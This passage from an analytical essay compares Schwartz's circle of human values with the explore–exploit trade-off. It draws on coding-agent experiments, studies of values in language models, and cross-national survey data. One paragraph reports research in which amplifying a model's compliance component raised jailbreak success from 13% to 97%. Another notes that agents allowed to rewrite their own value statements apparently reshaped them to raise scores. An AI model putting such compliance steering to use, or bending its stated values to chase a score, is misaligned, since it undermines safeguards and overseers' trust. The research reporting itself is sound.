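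Each round's agent in the experiment in a sense inherited code, because it received the work of a predecessor it couldn't remember. Conservation agents mostly kept this code, but they were instructed to keep it because it was proven, and they could run the scorer to check whether something else was better. The man with the funeral rites doesn't keep them because they are proven, and he doesn't make keeping them depend on whether other rites would score better.

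When conservation values are applied to an AI agent, the part of security that remains is caution about untested changes and a preference for stability. Conformity is lost, and tradition is reduced to reusing what has worked. These remaining parts of conservation already resembled a learning rule. An experiment that starts from them can show that such a rule makes an agent explore less, but it can't show that the rest of conservation works the same way.

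### How far the result depends on the set-up

The tasks rewarded search, and a failed experiment usually wasted no more than a round, because an agent could test a change before saving it and go back to the last saved version if the change didn't work. Caution therefore had very little benefit. If the agents couldn't run the scorer, or if one broken solver ended the run, agents given the conservation statement might well have outperformed the others.

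The wording of the statements also matters. Liang and colleagues used a language model to draft them from Schwartz's accounts, then edited them by hand. They later rewrote the openness and conservation statements as rules, as outcomes to weigh, and as traits of character. Conservation written as rules ("You MUST reuse the proven approach") averaged 478,644 in the fishing puzzle, about 33,000 below the original version. That drop is more than half the gap between the original openness and conservation statements, but with ten runs of each version it could be chance (*p* = 0.10). All three openness rewrites scored below the original, two of them significantly. The rewrites were also longer, so the framing may not have caused the differences.

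In another variation, the agents could edit their own values as they went along. The gap between openness and conservation in the fishing puzzle shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000, as the conservation agents' scores rose and the openness agents' scores fell. Most of the edited statements became longer and more specific to the task. If the conservation agents changed their statement because it was holding back their scores, they were treating it as a tool for getting points. In Schwartz's theory, people judge results by their values, and someone who gave up a religion because it slowed him down at work would show that he no longer ranked tradition very high.

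A language model's response to these instructions also depends on what it has learned from human writing, where cautious and adventurous people often appear along with their other habits. A few lines about proven approaches may therefore lead the model to adopt other habits of cautious people that the instructions don't mention.

### Schwartz's circle in language models

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, tested whether language models' answers fall into Schwartz's circle. They gave six models a 57-item version of his questionnaire, 300 times for each kind of prompt. They then mapped the answers, placing values that rise and fall together close to one another, and compared the map with one from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

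The models didn't produce the human pattern when given only the questionnaire's usual instructions. The mismatch, measured by the squared distances between corresponding points on the human and model maps, was between 0.42 and 0.92. It fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who cared about one thing, such as obeying all rules and laws. The model then rated that value highest, neighbouring values nearly as high, and values on the far side of the circle lowest, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the other values.

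That habit is enough to create a circle. Suppose a model plays four people, each stressing a different one of Schwartz's groups, and for each person it rates the stressed group 5, its two neighbours 3.5 and its opposite 2.

| Person stresses | Openness | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Self-transcendence | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
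| Conservation | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Self-enhancement | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |

Across the four people, openness and conservation have a correlation of −1, and openness has a correlation of 0 with each of the other two groups of values. These correlations match Schwartz's two axes, although the table includes no exploration or exploitation. The model can reproduce them by learning only which values people tend to hold together.

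Later work confirms the pattern with other models. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) prompted seven models with Schwartz's own short descriptions of the ten values. Every model produced a circle that scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for similarity to human data, where 1 is a perfect match. Models prompted with conservation values also agreed more with politically conservative statements than models prompted with openness did. The descriptions don't mention political parties or policies, so here too the prompt produced associated attitudes that it didn't state.

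How well a model matches people depends on how researchers measure it. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* by Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), 12 models and 35 people sorted the same 140 moral statements into nine columns from most to least important. Each column had a fixed number of places, so not everything could go at the top. The models' match with the human sample varied considerably between model families and changed with the phrasing of the prompt, and a model with a good overall score could still fit poorly in one region of the circle.

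The circle doesn't come only from prompts. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied several small models. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they compared a model's internal activity when its answer expressed the value with its activity when the answer didn't, both with and without an instruction to hold the value. The part that the two cases shared was arranged much as Schwartz's theory predicts, at least for his four broad groups, but the part that differed was not.

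Han and colleagues found that instructing a model to hold a value also added a component that was similar for all ten values and seemed to be a general readiness to comply. Strengthening this component in one model raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 13% to 97%. An agent told to be careful may therefore become both more careful and more compliant. Liang and colleagues' placebo partly controls for this, because it was also presented in the instructions as a set of values to advance.

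A model's answers about its values may also be a poor guide to how it acts as an agent. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on practical tasks in which two values implicitly conflicted, and inferred each agent's priorities from its actions. Security was among the top three of Schwartz's values for ten of the 14, while conformity tended to be among the bottom three. This is one more reason not to treat conservation as a single thing when describing machines, though it is consistent with Schwartz's circle, which describes how values vary together rather than which ones rank high on average. The agents' priorities also changed with the software around the model, and Liang and colleagues used only one such program.

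### Why a learned circle is poor evidence

One result in this literature seems to support the comparison directly. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a set of values, including "risk-taking", from language models' own output. Across the models, risk-taking correlated positively with self-direction (0.60) and stimulation (0.58), and negatively with security (−0.78) and even with conformity (−0.72) and tradition (−0.57).

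But taking risks isn't the same as exploring. The woman who could lend her savings to a friend's restaurant knew the odds, so lending would have been risky but would have taught her nothing.

A more general problem with using any of these results to explain the human axis is that the models learned from text written by people whose values already had this structure, whatever caused it. If Schwartz is right that conservation values serve to control anxiety, novels, sermons and internet arguments would be full of cautious people who respect custom and restless people who don't. They would contain the same people if the axis had instead grown out of a balance between exploring and exploiting. A model trained on this text would learn the same circle in either case, so we can't use the circle in the model to determine which explanation is right.

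The experiment with coding agents has the same weakness. Liang and colleagues could repeat it with a statement about honouring one's elders, keeping religious customs and not upsetting people, with no mention of proven methods. If those agents also stuck to column-based solvers, the result would be more interesting than the present one because it would show that the model associates tradition with technical caution. But that association could still come entirely from what people have written about traditional people.

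Better evidence would have to come from learners that have never seen human text, such as Köster and colleagues' berry-gathering agents, which learned only from rewards and punishments. Researchers could train many groups of such agents in worlds that differ in how much exploring is rewarded, then move them all to a new world with harmless taboos and customs to copy. If the agents that had learned to explore less also obeyed the taboos more and kept the customs longer, though neither behavior had been rewarded before, something like Schwartz's axis would have arisen from exploration and exploitation alone.

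## Does growth versus self-protection explain the axis better?

Schwartz explains the difference between openness and conservation by anxiety rather than learning. He argues that some values, which he calls growth values, express motives free of anxiety, while others, which he calls self-protection values, help people control anxiety and threat. If people hold conservation values to keep anxiety down, we may not need exploitation to explain them.

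The division between growth and self-protection doesn't exactly match the axis from openness to conservation. The self-protection values include power, which isn't a conservation value, and the growth values include concern for other people, which isn't an openness value.

### Two more ways to divide the circle

Schwartz (2022) traces the anxiety to uncertainty in the social and physical world. People may respond by avoiding conflict (conformity), keeping the current order (tradition and security), or controlling the threat (power). A shopkeeper worried about unrest in her town might stay on good terms with everyone, vote for whoever promises order, or buy her building so that no landlord can evict her.

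A second division separates values with a personal focus, which concern outcomes for oneself, from values with a social focus, which concern outcomes for others or for established institutions. The two divisions cross in the figure that Schwartz and colleagues published in 2012.

| | Growth | On the border | Self-protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal focus | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Achievement | Power, face, personal security |
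| Social focus | Universalism, benevolence | Humility | Societal security, tradition, conformity |

In the figure, hedonism is wholly in the growth half. Achievement is on the border because people may want success either to gain admiration and power or to confirm what they can do. Face, a value the 2012 revision added, means keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation. It lies between power and security, so it is self-protective. Humility can come from concern for others or from compliance with what they expect.

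### Forty-five degrees

Imagine a perfect circle with growth at the top and personal focus on the right. Openness is then at the upper right, halfway between them, and conservation is opposite, at the lower left. Self-transcendence is at the upper left and self-enhancement at the lower right. The two familiar axes are therefore at 45 degrees to the two new ones, and we can convert one pair into the other:

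openness = 0.707 × growth + 0.707 × personal focus

self-transcendence = 0.707 × growth − 0.707 × personal focus

The number 0.707 is the cosine of 45 degrees. A negative score on the first line means conservation, and a negative score on the second means self-enhancement.

Suppose a woman scores 2 on growth and 0 on personal focus, so she is unusually free of anxiety and attends equally to herself and others. A man scores 0 on growth and 2 on personal focus, so he has average anxiety and thinks mostly of himself. Both score 1.41 on openness, but she scores 1.41 on self-transcendence and he scores −1.41. We therefore can't tell from their openness scores alone which of them is less anxious.

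Growth versus self-protection divides the circle differently from openness versus conservation. It groups power with security and universalism with self-direction, whereas openness versus conservation leaves power and universalism near the middle. The published figure is also less regular than a perfect circle. Personal security is a conservation value with a personal focus, so not all conservation values belong in the social half.

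### Where would exploitation go?

Hedonism, achievement and power are more obvious places for exploitation on this circle than conservation is. People high in hedonism want pleasure, those high in achievement want success by an accepted standard, and those high in power want money and status. They all want more of something they already know how to recognise, which is closer to collecting known payoffs than keeping a fast is. This also agrees with the wording of Liang and colleagues' self-enhancement statement.

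An experiment that Schwartz describes fits this placement. Ninety students in Israel chose how to divide money between themselves and an unnamed partner. To cooperate, a student gave up the equivalent of 0.20 euros of their own possible gain so that the partner would get 0.80. Everyone knew the payoffs, so there was nothing to explore. Cooperation correlated at −0.37 with power, −0.19 with achievement and −0.18 with hedonism. Its correlations with tradition (0.12), conformity (0.01) and security (−0.08) were not significant. The students who chose the bigger known payoff therefore tended to be high in self-enhancement, though one of the uncooperative options maximised the student's lead over the partner instead of the student's own money.

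If exploitation were placed under self-enhancement, its opposite would also change from openness to self-transcendence, and openness would be its neighbour. Exploring and exploiting would then be compatible motives, which fits the positive correlation Witte and colleagues found between favouring high rewards and favouring little-known machines.

Neither a broad nor a narrow definition of "reward" matches exploitation to conservation. A defender of the original comparison can reply that the students who cooperated may have been exploiting too, with the partner's gain as part of their reward. But if a reward can be anything, exploitation has no particular place on the circle, and if it means personal gain, exploitation resembles self-enhancement.

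A better defense of the comparison rests on power, which is self-protective and so shares half of the circle with conservation. A man who saves compulsively because he dreads poverty is both collecting a known payoff and protecting himself. But he then resembles a traditionalist in his dread, and a man who makes money because he enjoys it may exploit just as much without that dread.

People tend to value security and power more when these are scarce, which also distinguishes self-protection from reward learning. Schwartz and Sortheix (2018), in *Values and Subjective Well-Being*, relate this tendency to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's older distinction between needs for growth and needs that arise from a lack of something. They describe an earlier theory that extends the tendency to conformity.

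### What the circle can and can't confirm

To test their figure, Schwartz and colleagues had people in 15 samples read 57 one-sentence descriptions of people with different goals and rate how similar each person was to themselves. A map of the answers matched the two new divisions as well as the two old ones. Universalism and benevolence swapped places in every sample, but both are growth values with a social focus, so the swap crosses neither dividing line.

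This result is less informative than it sounds because a flat map has only two independent directions. As the two formulas show, growth and personal focus are sums and differences of the familiar axes, so a map that fits one pair must fit the other. We therefore can't tell from the circle whether anxiety produces it. To test that, we need something outside the circle that varies with one way of dividing it and not the others.

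One belief in the same study does fit the split between growth and self-protection fairly well. People who agreed that it is hard to get ahead in life without lots of money tended to value power and security, and those who disagreed tended to value universalism and self-direction. Two weaker associations did not fit the split, as hedonism predicted agreement and tradition predicted disagreement.

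Differences between countries provide another test. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, measured how much people varied along each diagonal, using answers to a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire from 98 national samples in 33 countries between 2002 and 2008. Growth against self-protection accounted for 22% of the variation in answers in Austria in 2002, but only 2% in Turkey in 2008. In nine samples, from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, it accounted for less than 5%, about one question's share of the questionnaire.

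The division between personal and social focus accounted for 10% to 29% of the variation and was just as strong in poorer countries as in richer ones. The division between growth and self-protection was stronger in more developed countries. Its strength correlated at 0.76 with an index of development that included income, internet access and the share of women in parliament. Strack and Dobewall conclude that, of the two conflicts, only the one between personal and social values is universal. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz, who had found a similar pattern in some of the same surveys, concluded only that the circle fits "somewhat less well" in less developed societies.

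On average, the division between growth and self-protection accounted for about 11% of the variation in answers, and the division between personal and social focus accounted for about 19%. The axis from openness to conservation combines the two in equal parts, so we can estimate that the growth division accounts for 11/(11 + 19), or a little over a third, of the differences between people on that axis. In Turkey in 2008, the figures were 2% and 10%, so its share was only a sixth. Even if anxiety fully explains who favours growth and who favours self-protection, most of the difference between open and conservation-minded people remains unexplained.

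The estimate is rough. Some people agree with almost every questionnaire item, whatever it says. This tendency was stronger in the less developed countries and may have hidden some real variation in growth. Strack and Dobewall also fixed the angle of the axes in advance. But they cite a meta-analysis by Steinmetz and colleagues of 318 studies, which identified two groups of countries, one of them Eastern European, where the circle had flattened almost into a line, with the five social values on one side and the five personal values on the other.

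A flattened circle doesn't necessarily count against Schwartz's theory. If nearly everyone in a country feels threatened, nearly everyone may stress self-protection, leaving little variation to measure. The samples closest to the self-protection end did vary least between growth and self-protection. Fontaine and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people in less developed countries less often face a conflict between personal growth and security.

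### Gains, duties and values

Psychologists have also compared values with a more direct measure of whether people pursue gains or avoid losses. According to the psychologist Tory Higgins, someone with a promotion focus tries to get as close as possible to an ideal, while someone with a prevention focus tries not to fall below a minimum, such as meeting their obligations. An exploiter, for which a higher reward is always better, looks more like someone with a promotion focus than a robot that must keep its collisions below a limit, which looks more like someone with a prevention focus.

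Woltin and Sneddon, in *Associations Between Personal Values and Regulatory Focus*, studied this in Australian adults. Two samples, totaling 1,035 people, answered questions about the ten basic values, and two more, totaling 2,779, answered questions about 20 narrower ones. As expected, prevention focus correlated with conservation values. Its correlations with conformity ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the samples, and those with tradition and security were weaker. Its correlations with stimulation ranged from −0.27 to −0.05.

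So far, this favours self-protection over exploitation. But in all four samples, people with a stronger prevention focus tended to value power less, although power is a self-protective value, and benevolence more, although benevolence is a growth value. Of the 40 correlations between prevention and the ten basic values, 39 have the sign we'd predict from personal versus social focus alone. If we leave out achievement, which is on the border, growth versus self-protection correctly predicts the sign of only 25 of the remaining 36.

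Promotion fits the division between growth and self-protection better, with 32 of 36 correlations in the predicted direction. People high in promotion gave less importance to security and power. But nearly all of these correlations were smaller than 0.15, and many weren't significant.

The questionnaire may explain why prevention focus correlates with social values. One item asks how often people obeyed their parents' rules, so the scale partly measures obedience, and people may have obeyed out of either fear or fondness. Woltin and Sneddon considered growth and self-protection too broad to predict particular results. They suggest that power correlates negatively with both kinds of focus because most people rank it last, and strongly motivated people hold the usual priorities more strongly.

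The promotion scale was also unreliable, which tends to shrink correlations. In two earlier reports with smaller samples, people high in promotion cared more about achievement and, less consistently, power. If those results are right, wanting as much as possible belongs near self-enhancement, as the argument about exploitation implies, but the larger study gives little support for that.

### Are people with self-protection values less satisfied?

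If self-protection values come from anxiety, people who rank them high should be less happy with their lives. Comparing these values to exploitation gives us no reason to expect this.

Schwartz and Sortheix describe a model in which growth and a personal focus both raise life satisfaction, while self-protection and a social focus both lower it. Openness values should therefore go with higher satisfaction, because they combine growth with a personal focus, and conservation values with lower satisfaction, because they combine self-protection with a social focus. European Social Survey data from 35 countries showed both patterns. Satisfaction was also higher among people who valued benevolence and lower among those who valued power, but it had no general link with achievement or universalism.

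All ten results matched the predictions, but the model alone couldn't produce four of those predictions. Power has a personal focus, which should raise satisfaction, but is also self-protective, which should lower it. Benevolence has the opposite combination. To make predictions for these two values, and for achievement and universalism, the researchers had to assume how the two influences would balance, and several earlier studies had already linked power to lower satisfaction and benevolence to higher satisfaction.

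Still, power and benevolence are the useful cases, because either of the two divisions alone could produce the openness and conservation results. Power went with lower satisfaction and benevolence with higher, so growth seems to matter more than focus here, the reverse of the result for prevention.

The link between conservation and dissatisfaction also depends on where people live. Sortheix and Lönnqvist analysed 25 national samples and found that people who valued tradition more were less satisfied in less developed countries but more satisfied in more developed ones. In a study of ultra-Orthodox students in Israel, those who valued conformity more were happier, and those who valued self-direction more were less happy. This pattern didn't appear among students from the wider society. The easier explanation is that people approve of those who share their values, and enjoy being approved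 of. If conformity were always a response to anxiety, it would be odd for it to go with happiness wherever other people share it.

None of this shows whether values or satisfaction come first. Values may affect satisfaction, but Schwartz and Sortheix also suggest that people who feel safe have attention to spare for independence and other people's welfare, while those who feel threatened turn to whatever promises relief. That second explanation is closer to self-protection, and it means unhappiness could cause conservation values instead of resulting from them.

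### Age, education and political activism

Schwartz reports how the ten values correlate with age and education in surveys of about 35,000 people in 20 countries, and with political activism among 1,244 people in France. The last two rows of the table compare the average correlations on either side of each division, leaving achievement out of the first.

| Value | Age | Education | Activism |
|---|---|---|---|
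| Self-direction | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Stimulation | −0.37 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Hedonism | −0.33 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Achievement | −0.26 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Power | −0.09 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| Security | 0.26 | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Conformity | 0.32 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| Tradition | 0.33 | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| Benevolence | 0.13 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Universalism | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Growth minus self-protection | −0.31 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
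| Personal minus social | −0.46 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

All five growth values correlate with more activism and all four self-protection values with less, even after adjusting for age, gender, education, income and marital status. The division between growth and self-protection correctly puts universalism and power on opposite sides, which is good evidence that it captures something that openness and conservation miss.

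Education is related equally to both divisions, as expected if it lies along the familiar axis. Age is related to the division between personal and social focus. Older people score higher on every social value and lower on every personal value, including power.

Neither explanation fits that last result well. If people value self-protection more as they become frail, they should value both power and security more, since money and status protect people too. If people exploit more as their horizon shortens, and exploitation resembles self-enhancement, then achievement, power and hedonism should rise with age, but older people rate all three lower. Both explanations predict higher conservation values, so a study that measured only conservation couldn't distinguish them. These surveys also can't separate ageing from differences between generations.

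Narrower values show the same pattern. In an Italian sample of 388 people, Schwartz and colleagues found that valuing societal security correlated with age at 0.25, but valuing personal security at only 0.09. Valuing following rules correlated at 0.26, and valuing not upsetting people at 0.12. The older Italians seem to have cared more about the order of society as a whole, which Schwartz and colleagues attribute to people becoming more embedded in its institutions. If fear for their own safety were the reason, age should correlate more strongly with personal security.

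### Threat, wealth and other people

Self-protection explains the rise in security values after distant attacks better than exploitation does. It also predicts that power will become more important, as Schwartz says it does under economic hardship, and that growth values such as universalism will become less important. Exploitation predicts neither of these changes, and studies that measure only security can't test for them. If security rose after an attack and power didn't, we'd have to explain why people wanted one form of protection and not the other.

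If the axis reflects self-protection, wealth should reduce the need for protection, so richer people should care less about both power and conservation. Bandit theory makes no such general prediction. Strack and Dobewall's data favour self-protection, since the average person was closer to the growth end in more developed countries, with a correlation of 0.78. But a comparison between countries doesn't show that a person who gets a pay rise will become more open. More developed countries may also offer more options worth exploring, so the exploitation account could explain some of the difference too.

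Schwartz's account includes other people, whereas the one-player bandit problem does not. He distinguishes benevolence from conformity by a person's motive for cooperating. Someone high in benevolence has an inner reason to help, while someone high in conformity cooperates to avoid bad consequences for himself. For example, a man might lend his neighbour a ladder because he likes her or because he wants to avoid an argument.

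Self-protection gives the second man a motive that exploitation leaves out, but it doesn't explain why he protects himself by giving way. Another anxious man might protect himself by buying a bigger house and building a wall. The two men differ in whether their focus is personal or social. That difference accounts for much of the separation between conservation and openness, and neither anxiety nor exploitation explains it.

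### Does anxiety explain the pattern or only name it?

Most of this research infers anxiety from the values themselves. Schwartz and colleagues' evidence for the growth division was the position of values on a map, and Strack and Dobewall estimated both diagonals from the same 21 questions about values. If our only evidence that a woman is anxious is that she values security, it is circular to say that she values security because she is anxious. The Australian pandemic study was better in this respect because it measured people's worry separately.

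Researchers have also adjusted the labels after seeing results. Schwartz and colleagues first treated not upsetting people as a self-protective goal. When it sometimes appeared on the border with growth, they proposed that it may also express concern for others. Protecting nature, a growth value, appeared next to conservation in nine of the 15 samples, and they suggested that environmental damage had come to seem like a threat and that caring about nature had become a norm. These explanations are reasonable, but the labels are hard to refute if researchers can change them to fit the data.

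People can also hold the same value for different reasons. A man who fasts every year with his family may be unusually calm, and he might keep the fast out of affection for his parents or because he believes his religion is true. Schwartz's questionnaire would record that he values tradition, and under the theory this would count as self-protection.

Self-protection differs from pessimism, although the mention of uncertainty in Schwartz's account may suggest they are the same. People can also dread a danger whose odds they know, and someone who seeks power may enter an uncertain situation to bring it under control, which a pessimist would rarely do.

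A trial of treatment for anxiety could test whether anxiety explains the self-protection half of the circle. Researchers would randomly assign anxious people to begin treatment now or several months later, and measure all ten values before and after. If anxiety does explain that half, security, conformity, tradition and power should all become less important to the treated group. If only security became less important, anxiety would explain one conservation value but not the axis. If people became much less anxious and their values stayed the same, anxiety would not be maintaining those values, though it might have shaped them years earlier.
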